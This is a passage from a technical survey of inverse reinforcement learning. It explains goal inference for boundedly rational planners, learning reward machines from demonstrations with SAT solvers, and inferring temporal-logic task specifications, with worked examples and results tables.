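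To test whether people reason this way, Nakahashi and colleagues showed 29 adults the paths of warehouse workers. Each worker had a destination and a list of one to three items to deliver there. Participants saw eight paths for each of 22 jobs and tried to work out how many lists the job had and what was on them. The model's predictions correlated with their answers at 0.973, compared with 0.644 for a version that analysed each path separately.

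In one job, every path included a detour to item 5, and both the participants and the model inferred that item 5 was the only item on the list. In another, no path contained a detour, but participants and the model still inferred two lists of one item each, because workers passed those items too often for it to seem a coincidence.

In the model, a detour is very strong evidence of a subgoal. Each move costs 2 points and $\beta$ is 6, so two extra moves make a route $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion, times less likely than the direct one unless they serve a subgoal. This suited the warehouse, where participants had learned that workers should collect extra items only if this added no steps. For the taxi driver, the same reasoning would imply that the workplace was a required stop.

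Nakahashi and colleagues also simulated a helper that watched a worker set off, guessed what was on the list and fetched one of the items. After seeing only a few earlier jobs, the helper did almost as well as one that knew the true lists. However, the simulated workers had no habits. If a worker walked past a shelf only because the route was familiar, the helper might fetch an item that wasn't on the list.

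### Demonstrators who plan only a few steps ahead

A person may also take a poor route because they stopped planning too soon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who search for a partial plan, carry it out and then plan again. The planner is symbolic, meaning it describes states and goals by facts such as "the agent has the blue gem". This lets it use fast general-purpose search methods instead of computing a value for every state.

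The simulated agent can examine only a limited, randomly chosen number of states before it acts. During the search for goal $g$, it picks the next state $s$ to examine with probability

$$P(s)\propto\exp\!\left(-\frac{c(s)+h(s,g)}{\kappa}\right),$$

where $c(s)$ is the cost of reaching the state, $h(s,g)$ is a quick estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and $\kappa$ controls the randomness of the search. When the search stops, the agent heads for the last state it picked. It may therefore use its only key on the nearest door and find that it can no longer reach the gem behind a second one.

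The inference algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), keeps a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. As observations arrive, it gives more weight to guesses that predicted them and may replace those that didn't. It plans further only when a guess runs out of planned steps or the agent does something unexpected. Bayesian IRL, by contrast, must compute a policy for every possible goal before it can interpret the first move.

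Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL on four tasks. In the table, accuracy is the share of trials in which the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the agent's actions, and time is the average per observed step.

| Task | Goals | States | SIPS | Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 67%, 2.6 s | 92%, 0.2 s |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | about $10^5$ | 74%, 0.9 s | 33%, 154 s |
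| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | about $10^5$ | 91%, 4.2 s | 56%, 64 s |
| Recognising cyberattacks | 20 | about $10^{30}$ | 87%, 28 s | 5%, 1,069 s |

Bayesian IRL was better than SIPS on the taxi task, where it could plan for all 125 states. On the gem and cyberattack tasks it did no better than guessing, because its planning hadn't converged. A version of Bayesian IRL that saw the full recordings in advance, and concentrated its planning on the states in them, was more accurate than SIPS at this stage on all four tasks. That version couldn't be used to interpret behaviour as it happens, but its accuracy suggests that much of the difference came from how each method divided its computation among states.

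Many of the test trajectories also came from the planner that SIPS assumes. On recordings from five people, SIPS was 79 per cent accurate on the gem task and 73 per cent accurate on the block task. In a separate pilot study, eight people guessed an agent's goal at several points in ten trajectories, six of which contained clear mistakes or failures. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the inferences from SIPS and at 0.51 with those from Bayesian IRL. When an agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, people revised their guesses about its goal, and the inferences from SIPS changed too. Those from Bayesian IRL largely didn't, because it assumes noisy actions, which make it fairly likely that an agent will undo its own moves.

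The speed depends on a short list of possible goals. None of the tasks had more than 20, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues name as a limitation, along with the lack of any hierarchy among the goals. The agent also has no stored routines. SIPS could explain one strange detour as the result of a search that ended too soon, but if a driver took the same detour every morning, it would treat the habit as the same random mistake made repeatedly.

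### Larger sets of goals

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes the fixed list of goals. It proposes goals based on what the agent has done so far, then tests them with a planner of limited effort. In the block task, when the agent has stacked the letter "i" on "n", one proposed goal is to spell "pink".

Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, apply inverse planning to robots that learn from one to three demonstrations. An AI model that processes images and text proposes explanations of what the demonstrator was trying to do, such as putting the utensils in a pot in order of size. A two-level planner then tests each explanation $E$. The upper level chooses a sequence of operations $\pi$, such as picking up the spatula and placing it in the pot, and the lower level works out the grasps and movements. The probability of a demonstration again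 requires a sum over plans that the learner can't see:

$$P(\tau\mid E)=\sum_{\pi}P(\tau\mid \pi,E)\,P(\pi\mid E).$$

Both levels follow Boltzmann models, so the demonstrator can choose a poor plan or carry out a good one clumsily. Computing the sum exactly would mean solving many long planning problems, so Zandonati and colleagues use a faster approximation. In new scenes, the robot succeeded more often than it did with methods that planned with a similar AI model but didn't test explanations this way. Its success rate was 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration and 28 points higher with three.

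This approach allows for hierarchy in both the task and the planner, but it can still confuse the two. The explanation may contain ordered subgoals, so if a demonstrator always puts the spatula in first out of habit, the robot may treat that order as a requirement. The designers must also supply the planner's operations, which in this system were picking up, moving and placing objects. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) continues the work on hierarchy.

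Another way to distinguish a habit from a preference is to observe the person in a situation where the two lead to different behaviour. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses environments by how much they should reveal about the hidden process behind a person's actions. Such a test can distinguish between specific explanations, but it can't separate values from planning errors without some assumption about how the person plans. For example, an experimenter could give the taxi driver a satnav that makes the direct route to B as easy to follow as the road to work. A driver who went by the workplace only to find the way should then take the direct route, while one who enjoys those streets should keep taking the detour.

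## How can a reward that depends on history be learned as a small automaton?

A person's next step can depend on where they have been, either out of habit or because the task requires it, as in the hallway patrol through rooms A, B, C and D. A reward machine represents such a task as a finite automaton, a diagram of nodes and arrows in which one node is active at a time. The active node records the agent's progress, which is all the agent needs to remember about the past.

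Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018 for ordinary reinforcement learning, where a designer specifies the automaton. In IRL, the learner has to infer it from behaviour.

### A reward machine for the patrol

A reward machine has five parts: a set of nodes $U$, an initial node $u_I$, a set of atomic propositions, a transition function $\delta_u$ and an output function $\delta_r$. An atomic proposition is a true-or-false fact about a state, such as "the agent is in room B". A separate labelling function $L$ gives each state $s$ a label $L(s)$, the proposition that is true there (some versions allow several). When the agent enters a state $s'$ while node $u$ is active, it receives the reward $\delta_r(u,L(s'))$ and the machine moves to node $\delta_u(u,L(s'))$.

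The patrol needs five labels, one for each room and H for the hallway, and four nodes:

| Active node | Next room | Label that changes the node | New node | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_0$ (initial) | A | A | $u_1$ | 0 |
| $u_1$ | B | B | $u_2$ | 0 |
| $u_2$ | C | C | $u_3$ | 0 |
| $u_3$ | D | D | $u_0$ | 1 |

Every other label leaves the machine in its current node and earns nothing. After the labels A, H, B, H, C, the machine is in $u_3$ and the agent earns a point when it reaches D. If the agent goes from A straight to D, the machine stays in $u_1$. Unlike the flags in HIRL, the machine resets, because the arrow from $u_3$ to $u_0$ starts a new round.

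Pairing each environment state with each node gives the product MDP. Its transition probabilities and reward are

$$T'\big((s',u')\mid(s,u),a\big)=\begin{cases}T(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }u'=\delta_u(u,L(s')),\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad R'=\delta_r\big(u,L(s')\big).$$

The patrol has $9\times4=36$ such pairs. Four of them never occur, because entering room A while $u_0$ is active immediately changes the node to $u_1$, and the other three rooms work the same way. The reward now depends only on the current pair and the next state, so the product is an ordinary MDP that standard planning methods can handle.

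Suppose the agent is in the hallway cell between A and B, moves always succeed, neighbouring rooms are two moves apart and $\gamma=0.9$. When $u_1$ is active, stepping towards B leads to the next point in five moves and is worth 1.15, while stepping towards A is worth 0.93. When $u_0$ is active, stepping towards A is worth 0.93 and stepping towards B is worth 0.76. The opposite moves that looked like noise on the nine-cell grid are therefore each optimal in a different state of the product.

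*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu et al., 2020) proves that in tasks of limited length, a finite automaton can encode any reward that depends on the history of labels and takes finitely many values. If a bounded reward takes infinitely many values, an automaton can approximate it as closely as desired. But the proof gives every possible trajectory its own nodes, so the automaton can be enormous. An automaton therefore helps only if a small one can represent the reward, which is an assumption about the task.

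### Learning the machine when rewards are visible

Most early methods for learning reward machines let the learner see the rewards. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) showed that an agent could learn a machine from its own experience instead of receiving one from a designer.

Xu and colleagues based their method on L\*, a classic algorithm that learns an automaton by putting two kinds of question to a teacher. The first is how the true automaton treats a particular sequence of labels. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct, and if it isn't, the teacher gives a counterexample. In their method, a reinforcement learning agent finds the answers by acting in the environment and observing its rewards. On a set of office and Minecraft-style tasks, the method reached an optimal policy at least 88.8 per cent faster than any of three other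 methods.

An IRL learner doesn't observe rewards, so it can't answer these questions by experiment. Memarian and colleagues used L\* for IRL in 2020, but their approach needs an oracle that can answer both kinds of question.

### Finding the nodes from behaviour alone

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) removed the need for visible rewards or an oracle. Its learner is given the environment, the labelling function, an upper limit on the number of nodes, and the probability that the demonstrator takes each action in each state after each history of labels. The demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and, unlike the learner, always observes which node is active.

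The method relies on the observation that the demonstrator's action probabilities depend only on the state and the active node. If they differ in the same state after two histories, the histories must have led to different nodes. For example, an agent that starts in the hallway cell between A and B has the history H and tends to step towards A, while one that has come from A has the history A, H and tends to step towards B, so the two histories must end in different nodes. An agent can also behave identically in two different nodes, so matching action probabilities don't prove that two histories led to the same node.

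The algorithm uses a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical constraints:

1. Find all pairs of histories, up to a chosen length, after which the demonstrator acts differently in the same state.
2. Create a true-or-false variable for every possible arrow, such as "label B leads from node 1 to node 2".
3. Require each node to have exactly one arrow for each label, and require each pair of histories to end in different nodes.
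4. Start with one node and add another each time the solver finds that no diagram satisfies the constraints.
5. Form the product MDP with the resulting diagram and use ordinary IRL to find the rewards on its arrows.

To express the constraint on a pair of histories, let $B_k$ be a table of zeros and ones whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if label $k$ leads from node $i$ to node $j$. Let $e_1$ be a column with a 1 for the initial node and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $e_1$ by the transposed tables for the labels in a history, one after another, moves the 1 to the node where that history ends. Two histories $k_1,\dots,k_l$ and $k'_1,\dots,k'_m$ end in different nodes exactly when

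$$\big(B_{k_l}^{\top}\cdots B_{k_1}^{\top}e_1\big)\wedge\big(B_{k'_m}^{\top}\cdots B_{k'_1}^{\top}e_1\big)=0,$$

where $\wedge$ compares the two columns entry by entry and gives 1 only where both have a 1.

With one node, all histories end in the same place, so a single pair is enough to rule that diagram out. With four nodes and five labels, there are 80 variables and $4^{20}$ possible diagrams, about a trillion. Each constraint can exclude many diagrams at once, so the solver doesn't have to check them one at a time. It also doesn't have to run an inner planning loop for each one.

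A further constraint saves time when the task doesn't depend on how long the agent stays in a place. If a label leads into a node, reading the same label again must keep the machine in that node. The learner can then treat A, A, A, B as A, B and drop many redundant pairs.

The last step is a standard IRL problem, and knowing the complete policy makes it easier. When the constant in the Boltzmann model is 1, as in these experiments, every reward that explains a policy $\pi$ on the product MDP has the form

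$$R'(\bar s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid\bar s)+V(\bar s)-\gamma\sum_{\bar s'}T'(\bar s'\mid\bar s,a)\,V(\bar s'),$$

where $\bar s$ is a pair of state and node and $V$ can be any function of such pairs. The learner looks for a $V$ that makes the reward depend only on the active node and the next label. This gives a set of linear equations for $V$ and the patrol machine's 20 rewards, one for each combination of node and label.

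### How much history is enough

Shehab and colleagues proved that histories up to length $|S|u^2$ are sufficient, where $|S|$ is the number of environment states and $u$ is the upper limit on the number of nodes. If the learner knows the demonstrator's action probabilities for all these histories, the algorithm returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning it induces the same behaviour after every history, however long. For the hallway patrol, the length is $9\times4^2=144$.

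In the proof, the true machine and the learned one run side by side. At any moment, the environment state, the true machine's node and the learned machine's node form one of at most $|S|u^2$ combinations. A history longer than that must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that ends in the same state and the same two nodes. If a pair of long histories exposed a mistake in the learned machine, the shortened pair would expose it too.

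Listing all histories of length 144 isn't realistic, but in the experiments, much shorter ones were enough:

| Task | States | Length that guarantees success | Length used | Pairs of histories | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol without a hallway | 16 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.8 s |
| The same, with repeated labels kept | 16 | 256 | 6 | 168,341 | 7.0 s |
| Hallway patrol | 9 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.9 s |
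| Stacking blocks in three arrangements | 60 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.6 s |
| Stacking with a forbidden arrangement | 60 | 960 | 8 | 24,763 | 0.5 s |

The times cover only the solver's search. Shehab and colleagues say that removing repeated labels saved far more time in writing the constraints than in solving them.

The hallway makes the task harder even though the grid is smaller, because it lengthens the shortest history that reaches $u_3$ from A, B, C to A, H, B, H, C. The environment therefore affects how much history the learner needs, even when the machine has the same four nodes.

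The learner can often check whether it has enough information to identify the machine. For the patrol without a hallway, Shehab and colleagues had the solver list every diagram that satisfied the constraints. It found six, all of them the same machine with different numbering, because fixing the initial node leaves six ways to number the other three. Since the true machine always satisfies the constraints, it had to be the one they found, provided that the assumed limit of four nodes was correct. The solver also recovered the correct machine for the hallway patrol and for the first stacking task.

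### Over a thousand machines for one task

The last task in the table had a different result. A robot had to stack three blocks in one arrangement and then another, without passing through a forbidden arrangement on the way. If it succeeded, it received a reward of 1 at every step from then on. If it passed through the forbidden arrangement, it received 0.2 once and nothing afterwards.

The true machine has four nodes, including one for success and one for failure. In both of these, the robot acts at random because its actions no longer affect its reward. Its behaviour is therefore the same after success as after failure, so the learner does not need separate nodes to explain it. Over 1,000 different four-node diagrams satisfied the constraints, but the solver found only one three-node machine, apart from renumbering, in which success and failure share a node.

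The smaller machine fits the behaviour just as well and is easier to read, but its final node no longer shows whether the robot succeeded. Choosing the smallest machine breaks ties, as Ng and Russell's preference for wide gaps in value does, but the demonstrator's own reward may not be the simplest one that fits.

The method can also create unnecessary nodes, because it treats every difference in behaviour as part of the task. Suppose a person takes a scenic road home only after working late. Histories with and without late work then lead to different actions, so the solver must put them in different nodes, even if the person values the view no more on those evenings and is just too tired to look for the shortest route.

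### From complete policies to recordings

A learner that has only recordings must estimate the action probabilities, and two estimates almost always differ slightly. The journal version of the paper by Shehab and colleagues uses confidence bounds to decide which differences are too large to be due to chance. By a standard bound, with four actions, 100 visits to the same state after the same history are enough to estimate the action probabilities to within a total error of about 0.34, with 95 per cent confidence. Reducing that error to 0.05 takes about 4,500 visits.

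Some chance differences still get through, and a single false pair can force the solver to add a node or leave it without a solution. Shehab and colleagues therefore replace the SAT problem with weighted MAX-SAT. The solver must still produce a valid machine, but it can violate the constraints on individual pairs, and it looks for the solution with the lowest total penalty for those violations.

In the stacking task, 1,000 simulated demonstrations of 20 steps each left 24 possible diagrams, and 5,000 left four. Two of the four were versions of the correct machine with different numbering, and the other two were versions of an incorrect one. In the incorrect machine, a robot that rebuilt the first arrangement after completing the second would lose its progress. The same four diagrams remained possible with 100,000 demonstrations, and it took a million to exclude the incorrect machine.

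When the task included a forbidden arrangement, even a million demonstrations did not rule out an incorrect machine in which passing through the forbidden arrangement after completing the first one has no effect. To rule it out, the learner would need to compare how the robot behaves when it returns to the first arrangement with and without having passed through the forbidden one. But the demonstrator acts at random after the forbidden arrangement, so it rarely returns. The demonstrations therefore provide the least evidence about the rule against the forbidden arrangement, which someone checking the robot's safety would most want to confirm.

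The largest state space in these tests was that of a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to reach three poses in order. Dividing its joint angles and speeds into small steps gives about 17.4 million states. The number of SAT variables depends on the labels and nodes, not on the states, so a task with a few stages can still have a small machine. But the guarantee has no practical use at this scale, because for a machine with three nodes it would require histories of more than 150 million labels.

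Shehab and colleagues also used recordings of real mice exploring a labyrinth. The mice visited few of the possible states, and about 92 per cent of the estimated action probabilities were zero, so the researchers raised these to at least 0.05 to be able to take logarithms. On their measure, the learned reward's policy differed from the mice's estimated policy by 2.66, compared with 2.97 for a random policy. Allowing a third node increased the difference slightly, to 2.71. The method can therefore run on real data, but its reward explained only a little more of the mice's behaviour than random movement did.

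### Completing a machine that a person has drawn

In another approach, a person draws the diagram and the learner finds the rewards. Zhou and Li (2022) take this approach in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* because people often know the stages of a task but find it hard to choose suitable reward values. If the reward for one stage is too high, an agent may repeat that stage instead of moving on.

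In KeyCorridor, one of Zhou and Li's test tasks, an agent has to search rooms for a key, unlock another room, drop the key and pick up a ball. It sees at most a 7 by 7 area in front of it, and normally receives a reward only at the end. Zhou and Li first drew an ordinary reward machine and chose its rewards by hand, including small ones for opening doors. Agents trained on it had learned nothing useful after 5 million steps.

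A symbolic reward machine extends the diagram in two ways. The condition on an arrow can be a calculation over the whole trajectory, such as the number of doors the agent has opened, and the rewards can be unknowns, which Zhou and Li call holes. In their KeyCorridor machine, opening a door earns a reward only until the total from doors approaches the reward for finding the key. When the agent finds the key, the machine subtracts the door rewards it has given, so the agent can't keep increasing its reward by opening and closing doors.

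The KeyCorridor machine has eight holes. The designer can also restrict their values, for example by requiring the penalty for dropping an unused key to be at least as large as the reward for picking it up. Without this rule, the agent could earn points by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key.

To fill in the holes, Zhou and Li adapt adversarial imitation. They can't train the machine directly as the discriminator, because a small change in a hole can suddenly switch an arrow's condition from true to false, leaving no useful gradient. Instead, they put a neural network between the machine and the demonstrations, and repeat three steps:

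1. Train the agent on the machine's rewards, using the values that currently seem most likely for the holes.
2. Train the network to give rewards that distinguish the expert's trajectories from the agent's, while keeping its rewards close to the machine's.
3. Adjust a probability distribution over the holes so that the machine's rewards move closer to the network's, with a penalty if the average values break the designer's rules.

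The method is "hierarchical" because the values of the holes determine the machine's rewards, and noisy versions of those rewards determine how likely a trajectory is to be the expert's. The agent still learns a policy in an inner loop, but in each round it improves its existing policy instead of planning from scratch.

Zhou and Li used ten demonstrations for each of three grid tasks with keys, doors and obstacles. GAIL and a related adversarial method scored close to zero on all three. Agents trained with the symbolic machines learned all three tasks, and learned them faster than agents trained on the usual reward given at the end of the task. Using one demonstration instead of ten made little difference. Rewards learned in the 7 by 7 KeyCorridor also helped new agents learn in corridors of 10 by 10 and 16 by 16 tiles.

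Much of this success came from the designer's rules for the holes. Without any rules, the method failed on KeyCorridor and on the hardest task, a maze with locked and blocked doors. Rules that fixed only the sign of each reward were enough for it to succeed, and on KeyCorridor they led to faster learning than the full set of rules, apparently because the full set excluded some good values.

The learned values mattered too. In a larger KeyCorridor, Zhou and Li filled the holes with random numbers that obeyed all the rules, and the agents learned nothing. With the learned values the agents performed well, although there they needed about as much training as with the ordinary end-of-task reward.

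A diagram can suit one environment better than another. Zhou and Li designed three machines for the maze task. The one that performed best in a two-room maze did worse than the other two in a nine-room maze, possibly because it gave rewards too rarely there. The method learns the numbers but doesn't change the nodes or arrows, so it can't correct a diagram that doesn't suit the task.

### Learning the labels

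Both approaches need a labelling function. Someone has to decide that rooms matter and wall colours don't, then write a program that recognises each room. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this requirement, so the learner has to find the labels and the reward machine together.

The SAT problem gets extra variables that assign a label to each environment state. For a 4 by 4 grid with four rooms of four cells each, there are about a billion ways to assign four labels to the cells once the first cell's label is fixed, and each assignment can be paired with any of about 4 billion four-node diagrams. Histories of length $|S|u^2$ are still sufficient, but the learner must now compare sequences of raw states, which are much more numerous than sequences of labels.

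With histories of up to nine states, the solver found the correct rooms and the correct patrol machine. It returned 36 solutions, which differ only in how they number the remaining nodes (six ways) and the remaining labels (six ways). It also solved a task in which a robot had to travel back and forth between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone.

The patrol produced 414 million pairs of histories, which took up almost 25 gigabytes, so the researchers gave the solver only a random sample. They also developed an algorithm for choosing useful pairs. It starts with the 1,152 solutions that fit all histories of up to six states, then looks for a pair of longer histories that about half of these candidates send to the same node and the rest send to different nodes. It then queries the demonstrator's action after each history. If the actions differ, every candidate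 that sent both histories to the same node is wrong, so one query eliminates about half the candidates.

With up to 250 questions for each additional step of history, 29 of 30 trials had narrowed the candidates to the 36 correct solutions by the time the histories were 13 states long. Random questions still left an average of 378 candidates. The selected pairs took up about 0.15 gigabytes, and the total computing time fell from about two hours to one. Solving the initial problem with six-state histories took most of that hour.

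These questions are easy to answer for a simulated demonstrator whose policy is available. A human demonstrator would have to follow each chosen route many times to provide enough data to estimate their action probabilities at its end. The paper presents the method as a foundation, not yet a complete practical solution, and leaves noisy estimates and larger environments to future work.

The learned labels don't have names either. In the warehouse task, the solver grouped the four dangerous cells together but didn't name the group "danger". Someone still has to work out what the cells in each group have in common, which is easy on a grid of 16 cells and could be much harder with camera images.

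### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Even a known label can be unreliable when it comes from a sensor. If a detector has a 95 per cent chance of being right at each step, independently of the other steps, the chance of 20 correct labels in a row is about 36 per cent. If it missed a single visit to room B, the patrol machine would stay in $u_1$ while the agent moved on to C.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) deals with such errors in reinforcement learning. Its method, Prob-IRM, calculates the probability that each event happened, given the sensor readings. It then searches for a small machine that fits the recorded histories. Each history that the machine fails to explain adds a penalty, and the search prioritizes histories whose labels are fairly certain. The method can therefore ignore a doubtful history instead of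 adding nodes to explain it.

While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each node because it can't be sure which one is active. It learns a new machine whenever a history seems to contradict the current one. In tests with different amounts of noise, Prob-IRM performed about as well as methods given a hand-written machine, and better than a neural network with its own learned memory.

In Prob-IRM, the agent sees whether each attempt reached the goal and can use that to correct its machine. A learner that has only demonstrations lacks this evidence. If a sensor sometimes misses room B, the same recorded labels will precede a step towards B in some demonstrations and a step towards C in others. A reward machine always ends in the same node after the same labels, so the learner would blend the two behaviours into one set of action probabilities, much as standard IRL does on the nine-cell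 grid.

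## How can a task be inferred as a logical specification?

A task specification is a yes-or-no rule that determines which whole trajectories accomplish a task. It amounts to a history-dependent reward of 1 at the end of a successful trajectory and 0 at the end of any other. Like a reward machine, it can be a finite automaton, with some nodes marked as successful, or it can be a short logical formula that a person can read and correct.

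### Rules about time

Temporal logic adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$), "not" ($\neg$) and "if ... then" ($\Rightarrow$). Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use three that look back:

- $H\,a$, "historically $a$": $a$ has been true at every step so far.
- $P\,a$, "once $a$": $a$ has been true at least once so far.
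- $a\;S\;b$, "$a$ since $b$": $a$ has been true at every step since $b$ was last true.

Their example is a robot on a grid of coloured tiles. It has to recharge on a yellow tile and must never touch a red one, which is lava. Blue tiles are water, and a robot that steps on one must dry off on a brown tile before it recharges. The drying rule is

$$H\big((\text{yellow}\wedge P\,\text{blue})\Rightarrow(\neg\text{blue}\;S\;\text{brown})\big).$$

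This specification means that at every step so far, if the robot is on yellow and has ever touched blue, then it has not touched blue since it last touched brown. The sequence blue, brown, yellow satisfies the rule, and brown, blue, yellow breaks it.

Other methods use operators that look ahead. $G\,a$ means that $a$ is true from now on, $F\,a$ that it will be true at some point, and $X\,a$ that it is true at the next step. $a\;U\;b$ means that $a$ stays true until $b$ is true. In the hallway patrol, $\neg B\;U\;A$ requires the agent to stay out of room B until it visits A.

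### Joining tasks without weights

A trajectory satisfies "recharge and avoid lava" only if it satisfies both parts, so an agent can't make up for touching lava by recharging sooner. Numeric rewards can allow this trade. Suppose recharging earns 10, touching lava costs 3, and the discount factor is 0.69. A three-step route that crosses lava on its second step is worth $0.69^3\times10-0.69^2\times3$, or about 1.86. A safe four-step route is worth 2.27, so the agent takes the safe route. If removing a charger makes the shortest safe route six steps long, it is worth only 1.08, and the agent walks through the lava.

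Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues produced this failure with a reward learned by maximum-entropy IRL. With this reward, the robot avoided the lava until they removed one charging tile. Someone could retune the weights or the discount factor for the new grid, but the new values might fail after the next change.

A drawback of yes-or-no tasks is that they do not measure degrees of success or failure. Touching lava once counts as the same failure as touching it a hundred times, and no specification can directly express "run as fast as possible". A yes-or-no goal, such as winning a race, may be able to replace it. Two specifications can also conflict, in which case no trajectory satisfies both.

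### Counting violations

An early method for inferring such formulas from behaviour in an MDP comes from Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. They measure how badly a trajectory breaks a formula by the steps one would have to delete to make it comply:

$$\text{Viol}_\varphi(\tau)=\min_{N}\sum_{t\in N}\gamma^{t},$$

where $N$ ranges over the sets of time steps whose removal leaves a trajectory that satisfies $\varphi$. If the rule is "the door is always closed" and the door is open only at $t=3$, the cost is $\gamma^3$, or 0.73 when $\gamma=0.9$. A formula explains the demonstrations well if they violate it much less than random behaviour would. A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines formulas, looking for ones that are both short and good explanations.

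In a two-state test, the action "try" led to a good state 1 per cent of the time, and the demonstrator always chose it. When the method used only the states reached, it favoured a formula that nothing can satisfy in 18 of 20 runs, because the good state almost never occurred. When it used the demonstrator's actions, it found the correct formula, "always good", in all 20 runs. A demonstrator's actions can therefore be better evidence of the task than the states that result.

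The second test used a cleaning robot problem with 77 states. The algorithm never returned the formula used to generate the demonstrations, which required the robot to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. All 20 runs instead found "the room is always clean" and "the room will always be clean eventually", which are shorter and, according to Kasenberg and Scheutz, describe the behaviour at least as well. The action-based version took about nine hours on average. The method still has to build a product MDP and evaluate behaviour in it for each candidate formula, so much of the inner loop's computation remains.

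### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found a cheaper way to score a formula. They choose the specification with the highest likelihood times prior, and take the likelihood from a maximum-entropy model of the demonstrator. Let $p$ be the demonstrator's success rate at task $\varphi$, and let $p_0$ be the success rate of an agent that acts at random. With only $p$ to match, the model multiplies the random agent's probability of every successful trajectory by one factor and that of every failure by another:

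$$P(\tau\mid\varphi)=P_0(\tau)\times\begin{cases}p/p_0&\text{if }\tau\text{ satisfies }\varphi,\\(1-p)/(1-p_0)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the demonstrator succeeds 90 per cent of the time and random behaviour succeeds 5 per cent of the time, a success is 18 times as likely from the demonstrator as from random behaviour, and a failure is about a tenth as likely.

The method estimates $p$ as the share of the $N$ demonstrations that satisfy $\varphi$. The log-likelihood then exceeds that of random behaviour by

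$$N\left[p\ln\frac{p}{p_0}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}\right].$$

If random behaviour accomplishes a task 1 per cent of the time, five successes score $5\ln100$, or about 23. A rule that every trajectory satisfies, the counterpart of the all-zero reward, scores zero, so it can't rank first. But a rule that permits only the recorded trajectories scores highest, because random behaviour almost never produces them. The prior or the list of candidates has to exclude such rules.

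Scoring a candidate requires only $p$ and $p_0$, not an optimal policy. Calculating $p_0$ exactly can still be very hard, so the search avoids it where possible. Suppose rule A implies rule B and the same demonstrations satisfy both. Random behaviour satisfies A no more often than B, so A scores at least as well and the algorithm can skip B.

In the test, the robot started with the task of recharging and avoiding lava, and had to learn the drying rule from five demonstrations. A hand-written grammar generated 930 candidate rules. The algorithm calculated $p_0$ for 172 of them and returned exactly the drying rule in about 95 seconds. Joining this rule to the known task with "and" required no adjustment.

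### Templates for everyday tasks

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, also favour formulas that would be hard to satisfy by accident, but they don't model the environment. Their formulas combine three kinds of clause: a condition that must always hold, a subtask that must eventually be complete, and an order between two subtasks. They assume that each clause independently has a one-in-two chance of being satisfied by accident, so a formula with $k$ clauses has a chance of $2^{-k}$. Each additional clause that a demonstration satisfies therefore doubles the likelihood.

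This shortcut can mislead because "avoid lava" doubles the likelihood of every demonstration even in a room that contains no lava. In the model of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, adding the clause in such a room would leave $p_0$ unchanged and so would not raise the likelihood.

Shah and colleagues tested their method on 71 recordings of six people setting a dinner table. The researchers supplied the labels, such as whether a plate was in its correct position. The true rules were to keep one's wrists away from a centrepiece, to place every piece the meal required, and to put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With one prior over orderings, the correct formula was always among the five most probable. With another, the most probable formula also required the fork to come before the spoon. This was not a true rule, but all except four of the recordings followed it.

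In a simulated navigation task, inference took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. Another method, which searched more general formulas one length at a time, had not finished searching for five clauses after 24 hours.

### Demonstrators who react to chance

The maximum-entropy model has a flaw when actions have uncertain outcomes. It assigns probabilities to whole trajectories, as if the demonstrator could choose how chance events turn out. A demonstrator who slips and then corrects course doesn't fit this picture. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, replace it with maximum causal entropy, under which each choice can depend only on what has already happened. With $h$ for the history so far and $h'$ for the history after the next outcome, the values are

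$$Q(h,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[V(h')\mid h,a\big],\qquad V(h)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q(h,a)}.$$

At the end of the episode, $V$ is $\theta$ if the trajectory satisfies the specification and 0 if it doesn't. The demonstrator chooses action $a$ with probability $e^{Q(h,a)-V(h)}$. The demonstrator succeeds more often as $\theta$ increases, so a binary search can find the $\theta$ that gives the required success rate.

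The difference between the models matters most when a demonstration fails. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used a single demonstration in which an agent tried to reach a yellow tile while avoiding red ones, but wind blew it off course. The causal model made the true task more than three times as likely as only reaching yellow, only avoiding red, or having no task at all. The older model ranked the true task last, below random behaviour.

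### Merging equivalent histories

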